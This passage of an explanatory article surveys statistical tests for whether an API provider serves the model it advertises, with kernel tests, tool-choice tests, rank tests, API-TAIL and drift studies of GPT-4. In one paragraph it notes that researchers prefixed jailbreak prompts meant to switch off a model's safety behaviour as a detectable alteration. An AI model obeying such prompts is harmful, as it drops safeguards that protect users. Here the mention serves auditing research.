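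Other kernels do not have this blind spot. The one-hot kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, and its MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same. Statisticians call kernels with this guarantee universal. With enough samples, a universal kernel will reveal any difference, but an auditor with ten answers per prompt has far too few.

Suppose that two answers that have matched so far also match on the next token 80% of the time. They match on all 50 tokens with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Ten answers from each side to each of 25 prompts make 4,750 pairs, so about 93% of audits would contain no duplicates. The estimate is then zero whether or not the endpoint serves the claimed model. The Hamming kernel gets some information from every pair, because even unrelated continuations of a paragraph share tokens at some positions, and a substitute model that produces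 certain words slightly more often shifts many of these partial matches at once.

Gao and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On a mixture of prompts in five languages, the Hamming test detected a 4-bit copy 93% of the time and an 8-bit copy 79% of the time, while the one-hot test detected them 5% and 4% of the time. On code completion, the one-hot test detected the 4-bit copy 77% of the time, probably because a short function has fewer plausible completions, so answers repeat more often.

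They also tried a kernel based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Unlike the Hamming kernel, it can still match the rest of two answers when one has an extra word at the start. But it detected the 4-bit copy of Llama-3-8B only 15% of the time. This may be because the score is e to the power of minus the distance, so two answers 40 edits apart score almost zero and the kernel behaves much like the one-hot kernel.

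The Hamming kernel loses its advantage in one case, a copy with 16-bit weights (fp16), which differs very little from the 32-bit original (fp32). The Hamming test seldom detected this copy, and its power rose slowly with more samples, while several other tests reached perfect power with enough samples. This matters little in practice because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision, and Gao and colleagues treated both versions as honest in their audit.

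### What the simulations found

Gao and colleagues compared each original model with quantized copies and with a watermarked version, which favours certain words so that the provider can recognise its own text later. They asked each model to continue random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. Each simulated audit used 25 passages and an average of ten answers per passage from each of the two models, with up to 50 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% and repeated every audit 100 times for each of ten sets of passages. Median power was 77.4%.

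That median hides a very wide spread. For eight models, the Hamming test detected the altered versions this often:

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo-7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
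| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

The headline figure comes from the first five rows. For the other three models, whose results are in an appendix, the median of the nine figures is 43%. An 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B failed the test no more often than the original did. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-8B was easy to detect, but an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B was almost impossible to detect, though the two models have the same size and developer.

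The choice of prompts matters just as much. The test caught an 8-bit copy every time with French or Spanish passages alone, but only 11% of the time with English passages alone. Gao and colleagues had suspected that open-ended tasks would be harder to test than constrained ones such as code, but found no such pattern. Using more prompts, with ten answers for each, raised the test's power, and drawing extra answers from the reference alone helped slightly.

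Fine-tuning was easy to detect. After Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned for only one pass (42 steps) over 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate, the test detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the training data were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may not need to guess what a provider trained the model on.

#### Comparing text from different models

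Developers split text into tokens differently, and many APIs return plain text. To test for swaps between models, Gao and colleagues therefore compared the answers character by character, about 1,000 characters at a time. This weakens the test because small differences in wording soon misalign the characters. Power against the 4-bit copy of Llama-3-8B fell from 93% to 38%, and against the 8-bit copy from 79% to 30%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100% and 96%.

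Complete swaps are much larger changes, and the weaker test still caught nearly all of them. The researchers compared 13 models, including five from OpenAI, and the test had 100% power for every pair outside the Llama family. Within that family, it detected Llama-3-8B served in place of Llama-3.1-8B 76% of the time. It detected Llama-3.1-70B served in place of Llama-3.1-8B 75% of the time, but no provider would gain from that swap. The reported power is 53% for the reverse swap, which would save the provider money.

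The estimated distances between the 13 models help explain these misses. Models in the same family tend to be close together, while models of the same size from different developers do not. Gao and colleagues infer that training data affects a model's output more than size does. So a smaller model from the same family as the claimed model, which is the cheapest plausible substitute, is also among the hardest to detect.

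#### Settings that look like substitution

The test also detects changes other than a substituted model. When Gao and colleagues sampled the same model at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test flagged it almost every time. A provider that quietly ignores the customer's temperature setting would therefore fail, even while serving the right model. That result correctly shows that the output distribution has changed, but it could mislead an auditor who wants to know which weights are running.

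For their audit, the researchers compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model and flagged it only if it failed both tests. Accepting either version cannot raise the false-alarm rate, but it reduces power, as any composite null does. With the false-alarm limit also tightened to 1%, the test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-8B from its Wikipedia answers 7% of the time, though it still detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B every time. Allowing more variation reduces power much further. In *API-TAIL*, the Hamming test had zero power against a 10% substitution at 200 requests once the null hypothesis covered the usual range of temperatures, penalties and system prompts.

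### Subtle and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues are more critical of such tests, writing in the abstract of a revised version of their paper that statistical tests on text "are query-intensive and fail against subtle substitutions".

Gao and colleagues' own results support this criticism for lightly quantized copies of small models. Power against 8-bit copies of the six small models ranged from 6% to 79%, and was 30% or less for four of them. Comparing characters gave a power of 30% for Llama-3-8B, 15% for Mistral-7B and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The criticism doesn't apply to full swaps between unrelated models, which the Hamming test detected every time with 250 answers.

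Partial substitution is harder still to detect. In Gao and colleagues' simulations every answer from the dishonest endpoint comes from the altered model. If a substitute with distribution R answers only a share ρ of the requests, the difference between Q and P at every position is ρ times the difference between R and P. The MMD adds up squared differences, so

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R)

When the substitute model answers one request in five (ρ = 0.2), the distance is 4% of what it would be for a full swap. An 8-bit copy of a small model is barely detectable even when it answers every request, so a test with the same number of answers has almost no chance of detecting it at ρ = 0.2. The number of requests needed therefore rises steeply as ρ falls.

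### Testing which tools a model picks

A one-hot kernel fails on paragraphs because there are too many possible ones. It would work well if every answer came from a short list, as the answers to many requests to current models do. For example, developers increasingly build software agents, in which the model acts by calling tools such as a calendar or an email service. The model returns the tool's name and inputs, and some serving systems drop any text around this call, which leaves a text-based audit little to compare.

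*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's choice of tool to test its identity. For the request "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm", for example, the model can call create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event or book_calendar_event. All four do the same job and have identical descriptions, so nothing in the task favours one of them. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools for each request and records which one the model calls. Calling no tool and returning a malformed call count as separate outcomes.

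The kernel scores 1 if two answers come from the same request and name the same tool, and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of tool frequencies. If the reference picks create_event 60% of the time, schedule_meeting 30% and add_event 10%, and the endpoint picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, this request contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 before scaling. The auditor sums the contributions of 20 such requests, each sent 50 times at temperature 0.7, and gets a p-value by shuffling the reference and endpoint labels within each request. An audit takes 1,000 queries per endpoint and costs well under a dollar at typical prices.

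Wang and colleagues tried this on 36 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Gao's test did equally well on the same pairs. The tool test caught 66% of the pairs with only five samples per request and 94% with ten. With OpenAI's official API as the reference, the test told apart all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models without a false alarm. It did not reject any of the nine when they were bought through OpenRouter.

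#### Hidden system prompts

The main advantage of the tool test is that it flags fewer honest providers. Wang and colleagues compared five small models with and without a system prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. They tried three prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Of the 15 comparisons, the tool test rejected 1 (7%), Gao's test 10 (67%) and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test 8 (53%). Gao's test rejected three of the five models when the prompt was just a single space.

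One rejection in 15 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 30%, and longer instructions did cause more false alarms. In another experiment on six models, the tool test produced no false alarms with a prompt about safe behaviour, but two with a prompt from an agent framework that told the model how to format its calls. Gao's test rejected four of the six models under each prompt.

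Whether these rejections are false alarms depends on the purpose of the audit. A system prompt does change the output distribution, and Gao and colleagues claim only that their test detects such changes. Wang and colleagues also collected 50 answers per prompt for Gao's test, five times as many as Gao and colleagues used in their main simulations, which gives the test more power to detect any difference, including harmless ones.

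Hidden instructions are common enough for this to matter. APIs return a prompt's token count, and a count higher than the auditor's own suggests that the provider added something. In a scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% returned counts that differed from those the official format would give, though not always because of a hidden prompt. Wang and colleagues then ran the tests on nine endpoints, five of which showed extra tokens. Gao's test rejected eight of the nine, Zhu's seven and the tool test two, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

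#### What the tool test misses

The tool test records only the chosen tool and discards most of what the model wrote. A hidden prompt therefore seldom affects the result, but the test can also detect less. When Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their 8-bit copies, the tool test passed both copies. Gao's test also passed both, even with 50 answers per prompt, which fits the weak 8-bit results above. At 4 bits, Gao's test rejected both copies, while the tool test rejected only the Llama copy.

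The researchers attribute the signal to training, which they say leaves each model with its own preferences among familiar tools. But when they replaced every tool name with a random neutral string, the test still separated all 66 pairs in a set of 12 models. Part of the signal may therefore be a general tendency in how each model chooses between equivalent options, more like the biases models show when picking a random number.

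Wang and colleagues also simulated partial substitution with two pairs of OpenAI models. Each cell gives the measured distance, in millionths, and the verdict of one test:

| Share answered by the substitute (ρ) | GPT-4o-mini for GPT-4o | GPT-5.4-mini for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67, rejected | 60, rejected |
| 80% | 45, rejected | 41, rejected |
| 70% | 36, rejected | 31, rejected |
| 60% | 29, rejected | 24, passed |
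| 50% | 25, passed | 20, passed |
| 30% | 12, passed | 8.4, passed |
| 0% | 7.5, passed | 3.5, passed |

The distances follow the ρ² rule closely. In the GPT-4o column, sampling noise alone accounts for 7.5, which leaves 59.5 as the effect of a full swap. A half share (ρ = 0.5) should give 7.5 + 0.25 × 59.5, or about 22, and the measured value is 25.

With 1,000 queries, the test did not flag an endpoint that sent half of its GPT-4o requests to a smaller model, or one that did the same with 60% of its GPT-5.4 requests. Wang and colleagues find the table reassuring because a provider has to serve the genuine model for a substantial share of requests to escape detection, but it is less reassuring for a customer.

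## Scoring answers with a local copy of the claimed model

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can score the endpoint's answers with a local copy of the claimed model, rather than only comparing sets of answers. Answers from a substitute model usually contain more tokens that have a low probability under the claimed model. The prompts can be ordinary user requests, each sent once, so the audit resembles normal traffic.

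### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu and colleagues presented their rank-based uniformity test at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and draws 100 answers to each prompt from the local copy, using the same temperature and length limit.

The auditor then scores each answer. At each position, the local model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, an answer whose three tokens ranked 1st, 1st and 4th scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46. A high score means the answer contains many tokens the claimed model would rarely produce.

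Scores from different prompts are hard to compare. A request for a poem leaves many words open, so even the genuine model scores high on it, while almost every answer about the capital of France scores near zero. The auditor therefore converts the endpoint's score into a rank among the local answers to the same prompt:

r = (L + U × E) / m

L is the number of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, E the number that score the same, m the total number of local answers, and U a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the API's answer scores 0.46, and of 100 local answers, 83 score lower and five score the same. If U is 0.4, then r = (83 + 0.4 × 5)/100 = 0.85. Short answers often tie, and without U to spread the ties evenly, their ranks would pile up at a few values even when the endpoint serves the claimed model.

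If the endpoint serves the claimed model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers and is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute model's ranks bunch together, often near 1.

To measure the bunching, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and compares each one with the value it would have if they were perfectly even:

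ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed ranks are 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, the squared gaps add up to 0.34 and ω² is 0.36. Four ranks from an endpoint serving the claimed model would produce a value that large about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't justify flagging the endpoint at the 5% level.

With 100 prompts, ω² averages about 0.17 for an honest endpoint, and the auditor flags anything above about 0.46. Suppose a substitute's ranks lean upwards, so that the chance of a rank below x is x² instead of x, and half of the ranks lie above 0.71. If the substitute answers every request, ω² averages about 3.5 and the auditor will almost certainly flag the endpoint. If it answers one request in ten, the average falls to 0.20, barely above the honest value. The substitute's contribution to ω² shrinks with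 ρ², just as the maximum mean discrepancy does.

The test can also miss some substitutions. Evenly spread ranks prove that two models are identical only if the score gives every possible answer a different value, and the average log place doesn't. An answer whose tokens came 1st and 4th scores 0.69, and so does one whose tokens both came 2nd, so a substitute that gave one kind of answer in place of the other would pass. Zhu and colleagues chose the score by experiment, comparing five candidates on how well they separated a model's answers from those of altered versions. The log probability of the answer, a more obvious choice, separated them less well.

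### What the rank test detected

Zhu and colleagues tested it mainly on three small models, with prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens per answer. They compared it with Gao's Hamming test, giving each method 100 API requests per audit. For the Hamming test, they used ten prompts with ten answers each and compared the answers character by character.

They varied the share of requests that the substitute answered from 0 to 100% and reported the average power over the whole range. A test that flagged endpoints at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. A score of 0.64 is what an auditor would get by always catching substitutes that answer more than about 38% of requests and catching smaller shares only at the false-alarm rate. These are the averages for quantized copies:

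| Substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test detected 4-bit copies better than the Hamming test did, but neither reliably detected 8-bit copies. For the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test did no better than flagging copies at random. Results on programming and mathematics prompts were similar. Excluding the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which no method could detect, the rank test scored higher than the Hamming test in six of eight comparisons.

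Larger changes were easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues put three known "jailbreak" prompts, instructions meant to switch off a model's safety behaviour, before the user's text on Mistral and Gemma. The rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, against 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test. They also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples, either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers, and the rank test detected the change within the first of five passes over the data. When they swapped five open-weight models for one another, the rank test had the highest average power of the methods they compared.

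Both methods used 100 API requests, but the rank test also used 10,000 local answers and the Hamming test only 100. Local answers cost the auditor little, so it is fair to compare the tests by API requests alone, but part of the rank test's advantage comes from its much larger sample of the reference model's answers. Gao and colleagues' own simulations used 250 API answers and compared tokens instead of characters, both of which make the Hamming test stronger.

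A third method that Zhu and colleagues tried shows why the ranking matters. It used the same scores from the same answers but pooled them across prompts before comparing the two sets. Its average power to detect the 4-bit copy of Gemma was 0.017, compared with 0.392 for the rank test. The much larger differences between prompts probably obscured the small shift in scores.

All these figures assume that the auditor knows the provider's exact decoding settings. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the temperature or the top-p cutoff, the rank test flagged the change more readily than the other methods did. They consider this desirable, since a customer who sets a temperature expects the provider to use it. But a customer who sends a request with no settings gets the provider's defaults, which may differ from the auditor's.

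### Why honest endpoints differ

Two identical requests to the same endpoint can get different answers even at temperature 0, when sampling plays no part. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 three times gets 1,000, because it rounds each sum of 1,004 back down. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and the total becomes 1,010.

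*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains where the order of additions varies. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change how the software splits up its additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so another customer's traffic can change the rounding in an answer. When He asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City".

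When he replaced the relevant software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions slowed a simple speed test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42, which may be why providers don't usually use them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number and type of GPUs also change the answers. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, because a small difference early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

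These effects help explain why Cai and colleagues found no exact match between commercial services and their own copies over 100 prompts. They matter much less to a test that scores each token given the text before it. A tiny change in probability can flip a close choice between two words and change the rest of the answer, but both answers remain likely under the claimed model. When Zhu and colleagues ran the claimed models on a different type of GPU, the rank test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time and the Hamming test 8% to 14%, somewhat above the intended 5%.

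#### Software and its defaults

Serving software can make a much larger difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, GPU and temperature (0) the same. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. An 8-bit copy typically loses less than half a point on MMLU, so an auditor relying on benchmark scores could mistake an honest provider's choice of software for a drastic downgrade.

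Two of Ollama's defaults caused most of the gap. Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse words, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also adds a start-of-text marker to prompts that already have one, and removing the duplicate raised the score by 7.4 points. Llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, three other programs in the comparison, all scored within 0.3 points of the reference.

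Some differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. One came from prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts begin alike, but also changes the order of additions. Switching it off in Ollama shifted the same model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven of the 198 questions. For most programs, though, the log probabilities of the chosen tokens typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01, or about 1% of the probability itself. The gaps between programs persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on another type of GPU. Pape and colleagues ran everything on their own machines, in most experiments one request at a time. Processing four requests together changed the results of vLLM and SGLang slightly, but the researchers didn't measure how much variation a busy commercial service might add.

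#### Choices that providers make

Providers also change answers on purpose, which shifts the scores. A lower temperature or a tighter top-p cutoff makes the model choose likely words more often, so the scores fall. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts the odds of reusing a token by a factor of about 4.5, so the model picks less likely words and the scores rise. A system prompt can raise or lower any word's score, because the auditor's copy computes its probabilities without that prompt. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits usually changes the scores less, as the table above suggests.

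Formatting can also affect the result. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's API dropped the space at the start of Mistral's answers. This shifted every character by one place, and the Hamming test flagged the endpoint in every simulated audit. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of audits, close to the rank test's 19%.

### Testing against every legitimate setting

An auditor usually cannot find out which of these choices a provider has made, so the auditor tests a composite null hypothesis. In practice, this means calculating a threshold for each configuration in the legitimate set C and using the most lenient one.

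In the colour example, an audit of 100 answers with a single reference setting caught the substitute about 83% of the time. Now suppose that legitimate temperatures and system prompts can put the claimed model's share of blues anywhere between 42% and 58%. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5% across that range, the auditor has to raise the upper limit from 61 blues to 67. The audit then catches the same substitute only about 38% of the time with the same number of requests.

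Existing tests lose even more power. In a preprint of October 2026, Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank test and the Hamming test on 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. After calibration, both tests had zero power against a 10% substitution at 200 requests.

### Fitting the temperature and counting what remains

Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* to recover some of that power. Honest serving choices, such as a temperature or penalty setting, affect all of a provider's answers, while partial substitution affects only the substituted ones, perhaps a tenth of the total. API-TAIL tries to cancel out whatever shifts the whole batch and then looks for individual answers that remain unusual.

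Each answer gets a score based on surprisal, which is the logprob that the claimed model gave to a token with the minus sign removed. It is 0.51 for a token with a probability of 0.60 and 2.30 for one with a probability of 0.10. Some surprise is normal where the model has many plausible ways to continue. The auditor therefore subtracts the average surprisal that the model's own choices would have at that position (its entropy, H) and divides by the typical size of the random variation:

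z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal there. The local model computes all three quantities at a temperature T that the auditor chooses. Answers that the claimed model wrote at that temperature should score around 0, with about two-thirds between −1 and 1.

Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that at every position the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. The expected surprisal is then 0.90 per token, with a variance of 0.32. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Three possible answers would score as follows:

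| Times the answer used the 1st, 2nd and 3rd candidate | z at T = 1 | z at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A provider that samples at temperature 0.5 will mostly return answers like the one in the top row. Scored at T = 1, these answers look too predictable, and the batch's average score is well below zero. The auditor therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's scores sum closest to zero. This brings the scores of answers from the claimed model back to around zero without any information from the provider. The answer in the bottom row, which repeatedly uses the least likely word, is unusual at both temperatures.

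The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one honest answer in 740 would exceed that, or an average of 0.27 in a batch of 200. Real honest batches have more, because penalties and system prompts don't act exactly like a change of temperature, so some answers remain unusual whatever T is.

Mei and colleagues generated answers from the claimed model under each legitimate configuration and simulated 2,000 honest audits for each. They found the count that 95% of the audits for each configuration did not exceed, and used the highest of these counts as the threshold. The configurations covered different temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, presence and repetition penalties, and weights stored in 8 and 4 bits. The thresholds for 200 answers were between 5 and 8.

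For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so the auditor flags an endpoint with eight or more unusual answers, meaning answers that score above 3. If a substitute writes a tenth of the 200 answers, it contributes about 20. Roughly two in five of those have to be unusual for the audit to succeed, so most can look normal. Averaging the scores of all 200 answers would dilute the same evidence with about 180 genuine answers.

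Fitting the temperature also hides a little of the evidence of substitution. When 10% of the short Qwen answers came from a substitute, the average fitted temperature rose from 0.498 to 0.567, which makes unusual words look slightly less unusual. The effect would be greater with a larger share of substitutes, and at full substitution the temperature would be fitted entirely to the wrong model's answers. Mei and colleagues tested shares of 5%, 10% and 25%, so their results don't cover a complete swap. The other tests can detect a complete swap to a different model more easily than a partial one.

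#### Which parts of the method matter

Mei and colleagues repeated the audits with parts of the method removed one at a time. With the temperature fixed at 1, power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. A standard maximum-likelihood estimate finds almost the same temperature, but it gives more weight to answers with a lot of random variation. Replacing their equal weighting with this estimate raised the threshold for long Qwen answers from 5 to 10, and power fell from 0.69 to 0.06.

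Another variant used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, as an auditor would have to with API logprobs instead of a local copy of the weights. Power on long Qwen answers dropped from 0.69 to 0.08. Many of the tokens that reveal a substitute fall outside the claimed model's top 20, so the test depends heavily on having the complete weights.

### Results on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers through commercial APIs for $29.92. They classed 26 of the 37 endpoints as plain and honest (17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it). These endpoints used the temperature the customer requested, had no documented added system prompt, and either advertised at least 8-bit weights or gave no precision. One set of requests fixed the temperature at 0.5 and limited answers to 30 tokens. The other left the sampling settings to the provider, as a typical customer might,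 and allowed up to 400 tokens.

With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 endpoints was 3.5% on short Qwen answers, 0.2% on long Qwen answers, 0.3% on short Gemma answers and 6.9% on long Gemma answers. One endpoint exceeded the 5% calibration target, but all stayed below the 10% limit that the researchers had set. The calibration needed to cover penalties, because without its five penalty configurations the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 26.9% of audits on short answers.

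To measure power, the researchers mixed real API answers from known substitutes with genuine answers that they generated themselves. This table gives the power with 200 requests when the substitute answered 10% of them:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
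| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. Models from other developers were the easiest to detect. When only 5% of requests went to DeepSeek, power was between 0.56 and 0.96. The method also did well against cheaper relatives of the claimed model, such as the mixture-of-experts model Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A provider trying to cut costs is most likely to choose this kind of substitute.

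More requests helped in most cases. Doubling the requests to 400 raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 against the other provider's Qwen3.6-27B on short answers. An audit with 200 requests costs 0.7 to 15.5 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes of computing on one GPU. The auditor must also generate the honest answers used for calibration, but can reuse them for other endpoints that serve the same model.

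#### How fair the comparison with older tests is

These results look much better than those of the rank test and the Hamming test, which had zero power under the same calibration. But Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, and their preprint promotes a competing method. Their comparison also used only short answers. For the Hamming test, they collected two answers per prompt from each side instead of the usual ten. A separate check on Qwen used ten answers per prompt, a temperature of 1 and a smaller set of legitimate configurations. It also gave zero power, even with a substitute answering a quarter of the requests, so the number of answers doesn't fully explain the result.

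The choice of legitimate configurations probably matters more. For short answers, the researchers requested a temperature of 0.5 from every endpoint, and all 26 honest ones complied. The calibration still included answers sampled at 0.7 and 1.0. A test that fits the temperature can account for these, but the older tests have to loosen their thresholds for settings that no honest endpoint used. An auditor who first checked that an endpoint follows the requested temperature could use a narrower set of configurations and lose less power. However, six of the 37 endpoints ignored the requested temperature, so some allowance for it is reasonable.

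The Hamming and rank tests were also not designed for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues wanted their test to flag any change in decoding settings. An auditor checking whether the provider follows the customer's instructions might therefore prefer it to a test that cancels out the effect of those settings.

### Where API-TAIL fails

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the claimed model, Qwen3.6-27B, when its developer served it. On long answers, the test's power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests or when the substitute answered a quarter of them. The method only counts answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. An older release was probably trained on much of the same data, so its answers can differ from the claimed model's without being ones that model would be unlikely to write.

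The other provider served the same older release, and the method detected it 69% of the time on long answers. Since the two endpoints advertised the same model, the gap probably comes from how they served it, such as their default temperature or penalties. The 69% is therefore harder to interpret, because some of the unusual answers may reflect that provider's settings instead of the older weights. A provider that used the same settings for both models might be harder to detect.

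Quantized copies mostly passed. The eight endpoints that served 4-bit weights failed at most 1.3% of audits on short answers. On long answers, the three that served Qwen never failed, and the five that served Gemma failed between 2% and 53% of the time. Four of those five also ignored the requested temperature, and one of the four added a system prompt, so quantization may not be the cause of the failures. A Gemma endpoint that ignored the temperature but didn't advertise 4-bit weights failed 13% of the time, about as often as the 4-bit Gemma endpoint with no other known peculiarity.

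The test passes 4-bit endpoints partly by design, because Mei and colleagues count 4-bit weights as legitimate. A customer who paid for full precision would disagree and could remove the 4-bit configurations from the calibration. That might not help much, since the configuration with the most unusual answers sets the threshold, and in at least some cases that configuration used a penalty or a system prompt.

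System prompts cause the opposite problem. One Qwen provider states in its documentation that it adds its own instructions to every request. The method flagged that provider's endpoint in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, even though the calibration set included a default system prompt. No calibration set can cover every instruction a provider might add.

The false-alarm rates also depend on how Mei and colleagues chose their honest endpoints. They relied on providers' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting, and no outsider can confirm which weights those 26 endpoints were running. If one of them was quietly sending some requests to an older release, its low failure rate means the researchers counted a missed substitution as a correct pass.

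## Detecting that an endpoint has changed over time

Auditors can compare an endpoint's current answers with its past ones even if the model is closed, and they don't have to guess the provider's settings. Scoring answers with a local copy requires public weights and a guess at those settings. If the provider has always added a system prompt or a presence penalty, it affects the old and new answers alike, so it doesn't look like a change. The comparison can't show that the endpoint was serving the advertised model when the record began.

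### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task had 1,000 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in March but usually replied with only yes or no in June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

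The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime, and showed an even larger drop, from 97.6% to 2.4% according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a set. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. The March version's answers listed the possible divisors and rejected them all without doing the divisions.

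More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. In a talk that October, they argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed without any loss of capability, and that slightly different prompts would bring the old behaviour back.

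Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% above. Accuracy still fell, but the new data fit the objection rather well. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" for 98.7% of all the numbers (the paper's figure is 99.7%, but its two components add up to 98.7%). In March, it was right on 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites.

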